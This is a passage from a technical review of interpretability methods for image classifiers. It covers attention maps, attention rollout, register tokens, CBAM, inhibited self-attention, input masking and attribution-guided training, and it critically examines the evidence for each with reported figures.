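| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The weights were much more informative about words when the vectors hadn't mixed information from several words. This matters for images because the late layers of convolutional networks and transformers mix information from many locations. Jain and Wallace also deleted one word at a time, the closest equivalent of occlusion. For the BiLSTM, the average correlation between a word's weight and the effect of deleting it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

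In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" how important a part of the input is, but is not a fail-safe indicator.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the experiments with alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with its other layers. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights directly, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only possible one.

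In one test, they fed the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes notes, this network had an F1 score of 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights. With weights from a network trained to attend differently while making similar predictions, it scored 0.503. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words are useful. In distinguishing acute from chronic anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked as well as the BiLSTM's, scoring 0.932 compared with 0.931.

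Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing. The two papers are therefore compatible on the point that matters for dark regions, which is that a useful set of weights can still be a poor guide to what happens when someone removes a particular word. The finding that a second network benefits from the weights is stronger evidence about the information in the words than about the first network's reliance on them.

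They also trained the same network with all attention weights fixed to be equal, a test that would be easy to use on images. On a news classification task, this version had an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned weights. If equal weights work as well as learned ones, the learned weights can't explain why the network performs well.

This dispute mostly concerned simple text classifiers with a single attention layer, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concluded that neither side had definitive theoretical support.

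### Combining the weights of many layers

Transformers have many attention layers, so a map of the last one leaves out what happened earlier. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) describes attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input. For each layer's matrix of weights A, rollout adds the identity matrix I to account for the token's previous vector, halves the sum so that each row still adds up to 1, and multiplies the results for all layers:

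rollout = ½(A_L + I) × … × ½(A₂ + I) × ½(A₁ + I).

Suppose that in the first layer patch B gives all its weight to patch A, while A and the class token give all of theirs to themselves. After the adjustment, B takes half of its content from A and half from itself. In the second layer, the class token gives a weight of 0.8 to B and 0.2 to A. The adjustment halves these weights to 0.4 and 0.1, and the class token gives the remaining 0.5 to itself. In a map of the second layer alone, B is four times as bright as A. But rollout scores A higher, with 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.3 for A and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for B.

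The same paper compared raw attention and rollout maps with gradients and with the effect of blanking out words in a language model. Rollout matched these two measures better than raw attention did. A related method, attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes, was more reliable than rollout. But rollout uses only the attention weights, so it leaves out the size of the values, the MLPs and the class. *There is More to Attention* (2025) describes rollout as assuming that raw attention weights can serve as explanations.

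An ordinary attention map is the same for "horse" and "mule" because attention weights don't refer to a class. Hanna and Borth get separate maps by training a transformer with one class token per class. They also remove about two-thirds of its attention heads to make the maps less noisy. The resulting maps match annotators' outlines well, as segmentation requires, but this match measures how well the maps locate objects, not whether the classifier relies on the highlighted regions.

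Raw attention has had mixed results in tests on medical images. *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (2023) measured how well maps predict changes in the output, and reports an average correlation of only 0.10 for attention. Even this may be too high, because it counts negative correlations as positive on the grounds that an attention map isn't specific to a class. Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, compared methods on images of colon polyps, breast tumours, inflamed oesophaguses, and bones with fractures or implants. Attention maps generally did better than Grad-CAM but worse than methods designed for transformers, and their performance varied with the setting.

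### Bright background patches and register tokens

In many large vision transformers, a few patches of plain background are the brightest part of the attention map. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied these patches in DINOv2, a transformer that learns image features without labels. About 2% of its output tokens had a norm roughly ten times that of the others. These high-norm tokens appeared around the middle layers, mostly at patches that looked much like their neighbours.

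Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on individual tokens to find out what information they contained. The models identified a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time for normal tokens but only 22.8% for high-norm ones. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but far better for classifying the whole image. On photographs of aircraft, a single high-norm token gave 79.1% accuracy and a normal one 17.1%. Their explanation is that the network reuses the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

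A bright patch of sky on such a map therefore doesn't mean the classifier relies on the sky. The map can also make the object look unimportant, because the weights have to add up to 1 and a few very bright patches leave little for the rest.

To fix this, Darcet and colleagues trained the networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. The high-norm patches disappeared and the maps became much cleaner. ImageNet accuracy went from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2 and from 78.2% to 78.1% for OpenCLIP, and stayed at 84.7% for DeiT-III, so a map can improve a lot with almost no change in accuracy. But the registers did change the patch features. On one benchmark, a method that uses these features to find objects without labels improved from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP.

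Later work has narrowed these conclusions. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the main results for the largest DINOv2 model. But in the next size down, a patch could dominate the attention map without having a high norm, so the two kinds of outlier are not the same. Some small models also had high-norm tokens. In PVT-b2, a transformer that works on progressively coarser grids, classifying the image from high-norm tokens was less accurate than from normal ones (63.5% versus 69.3%), so high-norm tokens do not always store information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes high-norm tokens without retraining by editing the activity of the neurons that create them.

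In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored each patch by how similar its final token was to the class token, which is a different measure from an attention weight. In a standard transformer trained on ImageNet, the highest-scoring patches were mostly in the background. Masking the highest-scoring half of the patches in the input image didn't reduce accuracy, and could even raise it slightly. Masking the lowest-scoring patches reduced accuracy sharply, which shows that the classifier relied on patches the map scored low.

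Shi and colleagues say that the network uses background patches as shortcuts. In their masking results, the network hardly needed the background pixels, and the tokens at those locations had probably taken in information about the object. These results suggest something different from the shortcuts in Waterbirds, where the background itself influences the prediction.

Registers didn't fix this, since the highest-scoring patch lay inside the object's box in 42.7% of images without registers and 41.5% with them. Limiting each token's attention to nearby patches in every layer of a smaller transformer raised the figure from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%, probably because the classifier could no longer combine distant parts of the image.

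### The evidence for CBAM

Many later papers repeat an argument made by Woo and colleagues. They added their attention module, CBAM, to ResNet-50, and its error on ImageNet fell from 24.56% to 22.66%. In their example photographs, the Grad-CAM maps covered the objects better with CBAM, and the scores for the correct class were higher. They conjectured that the improvement came from "accurate attention and noise reduction of irrelevant clutters".

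The lower error is a substantial improvement, and CBAM also helped in other networks. But their own comparisons suggest that reweighting regions had little to do with it:

| ResNet-50 with | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No attention module | 25.56 million | 24.56% |
| Channel weights from averages only | 28.09 million | 23.14% |
| Channel weights from averages and maxima | 28.09 million | 22.80% |
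| Channel and spatial weights (CBAM) | 28.09 million | 22.66% |

The second row shows an earlier module, Squeeze-and-Excitation (SE). Channel weights, which apply equally to every location, account for 1.76 of the 1.90 points. The spatial weights account for the other 0.14 points, or 70 of the 50,000 test photographs. The paper gives one error rate per network, with no spread over training runs, so we can't tell whether such a small difference would recur. One alternative design for the spatial weights gave an error of 22.96%, slightly worse than having none.

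Extra capacity is another possible explanation, since CBAM adds 10% more parameters. It probably isn't the full explanation, because ResNet-101 has 44.55 million parameters and still had a higher error (23.38%) than ResNet-50 with CBAM. But CBAM also adds a new kind of calculation, which rescales each channel using a summary of the whole image, and this could help without making the network rely more on the object. Networks with CBAM also had lower error on the training images, which would be expected if they were just better at fitting the data.

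Woo and colleagues computed their Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional outputs, which the module has already reweighted, so the maps can change even if the network's reliance on the pixels does not. Suppose a deep location over the object and another over the background each have a feature of 1, and both features come entirely from the object's pixels. The class score is their sum, 2. A module then gives the locations weights of 1 and 0.1, and the final layer compensates by multiplying the sum by about 1.82. The score is still 2, but Grad-CAM now makes the object ten times as bright as the background. With or without the module, covering the object lowers the score to 0 and covering the background has no effect.

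The photographs are also only a few examples, and there is no measurement over the whole test set. Grad-CAM can highlight parts of the image that a network cannot use, so better coverage of the object would be weak evidence even if it held for every photograph.

To test the conjecture, someone could train several networks with CBAM, several with its spatial weights fixed to be equal, and several with no module. If the spatial weights matter, the first group should be more accurate than the second. Covering objects or backgrounds in the same photographs would then show whether the groups differ in how much they rely on each. This is feasible because the occlusion test in *Attention Without Grounding* takes 256 runs of the model per image.

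### Attention modules in medical imaging

*A survey on attention mechanisms for medical applications* (2022) directly compares ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, each without attention, with SE and with CBAM, and a small transformer similar in size to DenseNet-121. The tasks were to detect diabetic eye disease, malignant skin lesions and fluid around the lungs. The researchers trained every network on 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the training images.

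Adding attention didn't reliably improve accuracy, and several networks did worse with it. With less training data, the plain convolutional networks often did better than the versions with SE or CBAM, although we might expect the modules to help most in that setting if they helped networks find the relevant regions. The survey also raises the question of whether gains reported elsewhere come from the attention mechanism or just from the additional parameters. Because results vary between training runs, the survey recommends proper statistical tests.

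The researchers then made maps with LRP and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference input. They expected more complex attention mechanisms to concentrate the important pixels more, but they found no apparent link between attention and how the maps looked. Switching from DenseNet to ResNet made a much clearer difference. They judged the maps by eye, so this is weaker evidence than the accuracy results, but it does not support the usual claim that attention modules make maps more focused.

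The higher precision in the 2026 bridge-crack study doesn't contradict the survey, which found only that the benefit of attention modules is not dependable.

### Inhibited Self-Attention

A recent proposal aims to make transformers focus on objects and tests their behaviour as well as their maps. van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, replace the usual softmax weights with a difference. Let aⱼ be the raw score for patch j:

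A⁺ⱼ = exp(aⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(aₖ) (softmax)

A⁻ⱼ = exp(−aⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(−aₖ) (softmin)

Ãⱼ = max(A⁺ⱼ − αA⁻ⱼ, ε)

Here ε is a tiny positive number, and α, which the network learns during training starting from 1, sets the strength of the inhibition. The network then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

For the earlier scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the softmax weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the softmin weights are the same numbers in reverse order. With α = 1, the first two differences are 0.61 and 0.15, and the other two are negative, so they become practically 0. The final weights are 0.80, 0.20, 0 and 0.

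The method suppresses patches that score low compared with the others, whatever the sign of their scores, although Van der Wal and colleagues describe it as using negative scores that softmax discards. Adding 5 to all four scores would make them all positive without changing the softmax, the softmin or the result. The method also never reverses the order of the patches for a given set of scores, as long as α is positive. If a background patch has the highest score, inhibition makes it even more dominant. Any shift towards objects must therefore come from the network learning different scores when it trains with inhibition.

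To measure that shift, they introduced a score called Attention-on-Objects (AoO):

AoO = (sum of map scores on the object) ÷ (sum of map scores over the whole image).

They calculated it repeatedly, each time counting only pixels that scored at least a given percentage of the map's maximum, such as 90%. The maps came from a method that combines attention weights with gradients, and the object outlines came from about 12,500 ImageNet photographs.

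The experiment compared a standard small transformer (ViT), one with the proposed method (ISA-ViT), and one that subtracts two separately computed softmax maps (DIFF-ViT). At high thresholds, ISA-ViT's AoO was over 25 percentage points higher than ViT's. DIFF-ViT's levelled off at about 71%, roughly 5 points below ISA-ViT's but still an improvement of around 20 points over ViT's.

If the maps reflect reliance on objects, both networks should be much less sensitive to watermarks and backgrounds. One test adds a watermark of Chinese characters to every ImageNet test photograph. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry such a watermark, so networks that rely on it tend to predict "carton". Another test uses ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. For Waterbirds, the researchers fitted a new final layer to each network. The figures are averages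 of three runs, with the spread where the paper reports it.

| | ViT | DIFF-ViT | ISA-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 78.9% ± 0.1 | 79.1% ± 0.0 | 79.0% ± 0.1 |
| Points lost with the watermark | 10.0 ± 0.8 | 10.0 ± 1.5 | 9.3 ± 0.4 |
| Points gained on cartons with the watermark | 28.7 ± 6.4 | 31.3 ± 1.2 | 27.0 ± 3.1 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-R | 39.4% ± 0.1 | 39.2% ± 0.1 | 40.4% ± 0.1 |
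| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | 81.6% | 82.9% | 83.8% |

ISA-ViT did better than ViT on every row, so its behaviour changed in the same direction as its map, but by much less. The clearest change is a 1-point gain on ImageNet-R, which is much larger than the spread between runs. The differences in the watermark results are within that spread. ImageNet has 50 test photographs per class, so the 1.7-point difference for cartons is less than one photograph. ISA-ViT still loses more than 9 points when a watermark is added, even though the watermark usually lies outside the object.

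DIFF-ViT's maps showed most of ISA-ViT's improvement, but the watermark reduced its accuracy as much as ViT's, and it did slightly worse than ViT on ImageNet-R. It beat ViT only on Waterbirds, by 1.3 points compared with ISA-ViT's 2.2. A higher AoO therefore didn't reliably predict less use of shortcuts.

The method also had modest benefits in DeiT, a transformer that learns partly from another network's predictions. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 81.5% to 83.5%, though accuracy for landbirds on water, the other group with a mismatched background, fell from 88.6% to 88.0%. The gain on watermarked cartons fell from 28.7 to 23.0 points. This result is more suggestive than ISA-ViT's, but it is still based on three runs and 50 photographs.

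Van der Wal and colleagues also tested object detectors on photographs whose backgrounds they had replaced with scenes such as deserts and glaciers. The standard detector's average precision fell from 38.2% to 37.5%, while the detector with inhibition stayed at 38.6%. They attribute this stability to a stronger focus on objects, since the inhibited detector's AoO was 44.6%, compared with 42.5% for the standard one. But the DIFF version had the lowest AoO, 39.4%, and its precision also stayed the same, at 37.7%. They attribute that result to its lower overall performance, not to robustness. If so, a stable score alone doesn't show that a detector ignores the background, and the inhibited detector also needs further testing.

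Two additional experiments would make the results easier to interpret. Testing a transformer that differs only in having a sharper softmax would show whether the subtraction matters or whether any method of concentrating the weights has the same effect. Covering the background in the photographs used for AoO and comparing how much each network's output changes would measure reliance on the background in the same images as the maps.

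## Removing regions before the classifier sees them

An attention module can reduce the features at a location, but the classifier may still use information from that location. Developers who need a classifier to ignore a region can remove it from the input so that the classifier never receives its pixels.

### Why weights on deep features leave the background in

The logistic function and the softmax never return exactly zero, so even a patch with a very low weight passes some signal to later layers, which can scale it back up.

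Setting the weight to exactly zero doesn't solve the problem if the features have already mixed. Let b be the content of a bird patch and w the content of a water patch. After a transformer layer, the token at the bird's location might be 0.7b + 0.3w. Deleting the token at the water's location then leaves the 0.3w in the bird's token. A transformer can mix distant patches in its first layer, while a convolutional network does so gradually as its receptive fields grow.

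The two places to apply a mask are called late and early masking. Let x be the image, h the layers that compute the deep features, g the layers that turn them into class scores, and m a mask with 1 for the object and 0 for the background. With m′ as the same mask shrunk to the size of the feature grid,

late masking: y = g(h(x) ⊙ m′)

early masking: y = g(h(x ⊙ m)).

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, compared the two using the same masks for both. They trained networks to identify 200 species from about 6,000 bird photographs, with masks from a segmentation network that had learned from hand-drawn outlines. They then tested the networks on new photographs and on the same birds pasted onto other backgrounds. These are the accuracies after they had trained all the layers:

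| | Original backgrounds | Replaced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no mask | 89.6% | 76.2% |
| Convolutional network, late mask | 88.8% | 78.4% |
| Convolutional network, early mask | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| Vision transformer, no mask | 89.4% | 68.4% |
| Vision transformer, late mask | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Vision transformer, early mask | 91.4% | 88.8% |

On replaced backgrounds, early masking beat late masking by 8.6 points for the convolutional network and 14.0 points for the transformer. Masking the convolutional network one stage before the last gave 80.0%, which is between the results for masking at the last stage and at the input. We would expect this if the background spreads further with each stage.

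The size of the transformer's gap is less certain because it depends on which tokens the model classifies from. The version in the table uses the class token and the average of the patch tokens together. With the patch average alone, late masking reached 84.5% and early masking 89.2%, a gap of only 4.7 points. With the class token alone, late masking reached 80.5%, so the combination did worse under late masking than either did alone.

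The network also has to train on masked images. When Aniraj and colleagues trained only the final layer of the convolutional network on complete photographs, its accuracy was 88.0% with the original backgrounds and 77.5% with the backgrounds blacked out at test time. The training photographs had no blacked-out backgrounds, and this mismatch causes the missingness bias that also affects occlusion tests.

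### A transformer that chooses its own mask

Early masking requires knowing where the object is. A ready-made segmentation model can often supply the outline, and *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that this simple approach beat more elaborate defences against misleading backgrounds on every benchmark tested. But finding the relevant region sometimes requires context, since a small dark shape may be recognisable as a bird only because it is sitting on a branch.

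The group that compared early and late masking proposed a two-stage transformer in 2025 and revised it in 2026. A selector processes the whole image and selects which patches to keep, and a classifier then processes the image again using only those patches.

1. The selector computes a token for each patch and compares it with several learned vectors, called prototypes. K of them stand for parts of the object, such as a head or a wing, and one stands for the background.
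2. Each patch goes to one prototype. Patches assigned to any of the K parts get a 1 in the mask, and background patches get a 0.
3. In every layer of the classifier, the software adds −∞ to the raw attention scores of the discarded patches before the softmax. Since exp(−∞) is 0, their weights are exactly 0. If four patches have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the selector discards the last two, the weights are 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0.

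The selector learns from class labels, without outlines, and from extra training terms that encourage coherent parts. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, because a slight change in a patch's score usually leaves its mask value unchanged. The group therefore uses a *straight-through* gradient so that the classifier's errors can still train the selector. The classifier receives the hard mask, but training computes the gradient as if the mask had contained the soft value behind it. Suppose a patch has a soft value of 0.6 and a hard value of 1. If the classifier would do better with less of that patch, training lowers the soft value a little, and after enough such steps the patch drops out of the mask.

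Both stages start from DINOv2, or from a version of it for X-rays in the medical test. The group compared the model with several baselines:

| Test | Baseline | Two-stage model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species on replaced backgrounds, accuracy | 76.6% | 86.2% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs in varying surroundings), worst-group accuracy | 81.0% | 88.6% |
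| ImageNet-9, points lost with a background from another class | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Chest X-rays, worst-group AUROC | 54.3% | 65.9% |

On Waterbirds and MetaShift, early masking also beat late masking when both used ground-truth outlines. Only early masking with those outlines did better than the two-stage model on these datasets.

ImageNet-9 measures sensitivity to backgrounds by pasting an object onto the background of another photograph, from either the same class or a random class. Between these two conditions, DINOv2's accuracy fell 6.0 points, from 93.1% to 87.1%, and the two-stage model's fell 2.4 points, from 93.5% to 91.1%. DINOv2 is a fairly weak baseline here, since a transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet labels lost 4.6 points.

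The group also tested which parts of the design matter. Without the second stage, accuracy on the replaced bird backgrounds fell from 86.1% to 76.0%, and worst-group accuracy on MetaShift fell from 88.6% to 75.5%. Replacing the binary mask with a soft one, still applied at the input, reduced these accuracies only to 85.7% and 86.3%. Restarting from the pixels therefore accounts for most of the measured gain, and the binary mask's exact zeros matter more for the guarantee than for these scores.

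The MetaShift result also depends on the settings. It comes from a model with four parts. With eight parts, worst-group accuracy was 78.8%, below the baseline. During training, the model randomly drops some parts so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. With dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, worst-group accuracy was 86.0%, 82.0%, 88.6% and 84.3%. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so differences of a few points on this dataset may be due to chance.

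The X-ray experiment tests the same problem as the pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest tubes. Average AUROC hardly changed (92.1% against 92.6% for the baseline), but the worst group improved by more than 11 points. But an older method using a ResNet-50 and no outlines had already reached 63.4%, and a network trained with doctors' outlines of the disease reached 82.0%. Letting the model find its own region was much less effective here than using those outlines.

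### What the mask guarantees

Write the model's output as y = g(x, m(x)), where m(x) is the mask that the selector computes from the whole image and g is the classifier. Let x′ be a second image that matches x in every kept patch but has a different background. Then

g(x′, m(x)) = g(x, m(x)).

If the mask is held fixed, nothing in the discarded patches can change the output, whatever the image and however training went. The dark regions of an attribution map may still affect the output.

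But when the whole model runs on x′, the selector computes a new mask, m(x′), and the output may change. This happens in the group's own examples. When they gave their bird model unfamiliar backgrounds, the selector often selected background objects as parts of the bird. With eight parts, the overlap between the selected region and the true outline (their shared area divided by their combined area) averaged 68.6%. Removing patches that matched no prototype well raised the overlap to 72.4% and accuracy from 86.2% to 86.9%.

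The kept region can also contain a shortcut. In the eight-part MetaShift model, one part mostly covered indoor furnishings, which tend to appear with cats. Removing it raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%. In the X-ray model, one part covered the middle of the chest, where pneumothorax is rare but drainage tubes are common. Removing that part raised the worst group's AUROC by 1.4 points and lowered the average by 1.5. These repairs are easy because each part is explicit, but choosing which part to remove by its effect on the worst group requires images with group labels.

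Finally, the classifier doesn't have to use everything it receives. It could identify a bird by its beak and ignore the wings, even though the mask keeps both. The mask therefore shows that the classifier can't use the pixels in patches marked 0, but not which of the patches marked 1 it uses.

### Information in the shape of the mask

The classifier's input shows which patches were kept, so the selector can pass on information through its choice of patches. Suppose the selector keeps a bird's legs when the background is water and discards them when it is land. The classifier can learn to label birds as landbirds when their legs are missing from the input. It will then misclassify a duck standing in a field, even though it never receives a pixel of water.

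A mask alone can contain enough information to classify most images. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* trained a network to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10 using only black-and-white masks marking the pixels that an attribution method had ranked highest. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

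The risk is greater when the selector and the classifier train together, because they can develop a code for the class. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) let the selector in L2X, an explanation method of this kind, pass on only one pixel of each handwritten digit. The classifier still identified 96.0% of the digits. A single pixel's brightness isn't enough to distinguish ten digits. The selector had recognised the digit itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it chose.

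Jethani and colleagues also proved that the training objective itself can favour this behaviour. If the image fully determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and the objective penalises each selected pixel, then the best solution selects at most one pixel per image. The proof doesn't directly apply to the two-stage transformer, whose training terms are different and favour coherent parts. But its selector and classifier train together, so it's worth checking whether the selector encodes the label in its choice of regions.

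A small network trained to predict the background from the mask alone can test whether the mask reveals anything about the background. The images should show birds of a single species, half on water and half on land. If the network beats chance on new images, the mask does contain information about the background. Pasting each bird onto several backgrounds and running the whole model again would show whether the classifier uses that information. Predicting the class from the mask would be a poor check, since a heron's outline is legitimate evidence that the bird is a heron.

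A classifier can also recognise a removed object from the outline of the hole. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, covered objects in photographs, such as sunglasses, with masks of exactly the same shape. They also cut each mask into quarters and moved the quarters to opposite corners, which hides about the same area but usually leaves some of the object visible. A network that ignores the mask's shape should do much better with the broken mask than with the intact one. For sunglasses and obelisks, this difference was much smaller with black or grey masks than with their own masking method, which suggests that the network was partly recognising the objects from the shape of the mask.

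Layer masking lets a convolutional network skip the hidden pixels, much as a transformer can skip patches. It clears the masked area at every layer and fills a narrow border with the average of neighbouring values, so that the filters don't respond to an artificial edge. ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet without retraining when layer masking removed a random half of the image in 16 × 16-pixel patches.

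Another remedy is to make the removal hard to detect. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) replaces unselected features with random values drawn from the data instead of a fixed value such as zero. If the replacements follow the correct distribution given the selected features, the classifier can't distinguish real features from replaced ones, so the selection can't act as a code. Because that distribution is hard to model, *Hide&Seek* draws each feature independently. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, but independently drawn pixels in a photograph would look like noise, so a classifier might still learn to recognise the replaced areas.

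### Hiding what the network already uses

Masking can stop a classifier from using a region, but it can't make the classifier use another one. The only way a mask can encourage use of a neglected region is by hiding the alternatives. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, developed a training method that does this:

1. Train a network on the original images as usual.
2. Use a variant of Grad-CAM to make an attribution map of each training image for the class the network predicts.
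3. Black out every pixel whose score is more than two standard deviations above that map's average.
4. Train the network on the blacked-out images for one more pass, with a low learning rate.

They chose the threshold by trial. A lower one removed too much of the image, and a higher one removed almost nothing. Training for more than one pass made the network forget what it had learned before.

One test of MaskTune used MNIST digits, with 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other. A small blue square appeared in the corner of 99% of the training images in the first class and 1% of those in the second. MaskTune did much better than ordinary training on test images where the square was missing or appeared with the wrong class. It also clearly beat a version that blacked out random areas, so the benefit came from hiding the area the map highlighted rather than from masking in general.

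On photographs, MaskTune improved accuracy on the worst group but somewhat reduced average accuracy. The Waterbirds figures use a version of the dataset that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected because some backgrounds contained extra birds and some labels were wrong. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and under 1% of the training images show blond men. The ordinary CelebA figures come from earlier work.

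| | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, MaskTune | Average, ordinary training | Average, MaskTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (corrected) | 80.8% ± 1.3 | 86.4% ± 1.9 | 94.0% ± 0.2 | 93.0% ± 0.7 |
| CelebA hair colour | 47.2% | 78.0% ± 1.2 | 95.6% | 91.3% ± 0.1 |

Correcting the Waterbirds dataset mattered more than applying MaskTune. With ordinary training, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from a published 60% to 80.8%, so many of the apparent errors had come from the data.

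On ImageNet-9, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 78.6% with random backgrounds and from 89.8% to 91.1% with backgrounds from the same class, so the loss from a misleading background shrank only from 14.2 points to 12.5. The network had become somewhat better at recognising objects but still depended heavily on the background.

This is a reasonable outcome for the method, because nothing in the extra pass penalises use of the original cue. The cue is absent from those images, so the network can learn a second one and still use the first when it is present. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues aim for a network that uses more cues and accept that some may be spurious.

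MaskTune also hides the first cue whether or not it was a bad one. If a network already recognises waterbirds by their bills, MaskTune hides the bills and may train it to use the water instead. It can hide only what the map highlights, so a blurred background that decides the prediction but looks dim on the map would stay in the training images. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues mention another cue it may miss, a slight colour shift that some cameras add to every pixel.

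### When the removed evidence was useful

Hiding a good cue during training could reduce a classifier's accuracy. If the classifier that distinguishes horses from mules by their ears is trained with the ears hidden and learns to use the tail and mane instead, its accuracy on complete photographs falls from 90% to 80%, because the tail and mane together are no more accurate than either alone. If it learns to use all three cues, its accuracy rises to 92.8%. In both cases the network would use the tail and mane more, and only a test on complete photographs would show whether that had helped.

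Removing the background can also remove a suppressor, such as the healthy skin beside a mole. The background seems to have added little for the bird species, since the networks with early masks were slightly more accurate even on the original backgrounds once all their layers had trained. The same may not be true of X-rays, where an enlarged heart outside the marked area may be good evidence of congestion.

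Developers who want to keep the background visible can instead change the training images to weaken the link between background and label. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) takes this approach.

Another option is to keep both the original network and the one trained with the cues the original relies on most hidden, and pass an image to a person when the two disagree. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested a version that multiplies the two networks' probabilities and rejects the image when the product is low. On CIFAR-10, rejecting about 5% of the images gave an error rate of 6.5% on the rest, compared with 8.7% when a single network rejected the images it was least confident about.

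## Training a model to produce a different map

Developers can change how a network is trained instead of adding a module or a mask. They compute an attribution map for each training image and add a term to the loss that is lower when the map looks the way they want. Training may then make the network rely on different parts of the image, or it may change only the map.

### Penalizing gradients in a marked region

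Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start from a mask A, where Aₙᵢ is 1 if an annotator has marked pixel i of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Their loss is

loss = −Σₙₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙᵢ ( Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ².

Here pₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k for image n, yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, xₙᵢ is the value of pixel i in image n, and θⱼ are the network's weights. Without the λ₁ term, this is an ordinary classification loss that discourages large weights. The λ₁ term adds the squared gradient of the log probabilities at each marked pixel, multiplied by λ₁. In most of the experiments λ₁ was 1,000, so a marked pixel with a gradient of 0.02 would add 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 to the loss.

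The penalty limits how much the output responds to tiny changes in the marked pixels of the training images. It has no term that increases the gradient anywhere else. Ross and colleagues decided against one because an important pixel can rightly have a small gradient when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. The loss therefore encourages a network to use a neglected region only indirectly, by penalizing large gradients in the marked pixels.

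Using log probabilities keeps the penalty from fading as the network becomes confident. With two classes, the penalized gradient equals (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the raw score. At p = 0.95, its size is 90% of the raw score's gradient, whereas the gradient of the probability would be about 5%. The penalty vanishes at p = 0.5, when the network is undecided.

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on MNIST digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the square's shade revealed the digit, and in the test images it was random. Ordinary training gave 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on plain MNIST. This is good evidence that what the network relied on changed, because it comes from the network's predictions on altered images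 and not from its maps.

### Supervising Grad-CAM maps

Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, made Grad-CAM maps part of training in two ways:

- They hide the area where the map is bright, run the network on the rest of the image, and add the remaining class score to the loss. This term is low when the map covers everything the network needs to recognise the class.
- For a few images with hand-drawn outlines, they add the squared difference between the map and the outline.

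They trained networks on PASCAL VOC, where boats nearly always appear on water, and tested them on 50 photographs of boats out of water and 50 of water without boats.

| Test photographs | Ordinary training | Hiding term only | With 9 boat outlines | With 78 boat outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats without water | 42% | 48% | 64% | 84% |
| Water without boats | 30% | 62% | 68% | 84% |

The gain from 78 outlines is large, and it is again a gain in the network's answers rather than its maps. The maps may not explain all of it. Once the map covers the boat, hiding the bright area leaves a picture of water without a boat, and training lowers the "boat" score for that picture. The network is then being trained on the kind of image that makes up half of the test.

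### Requiring the map to move with the image

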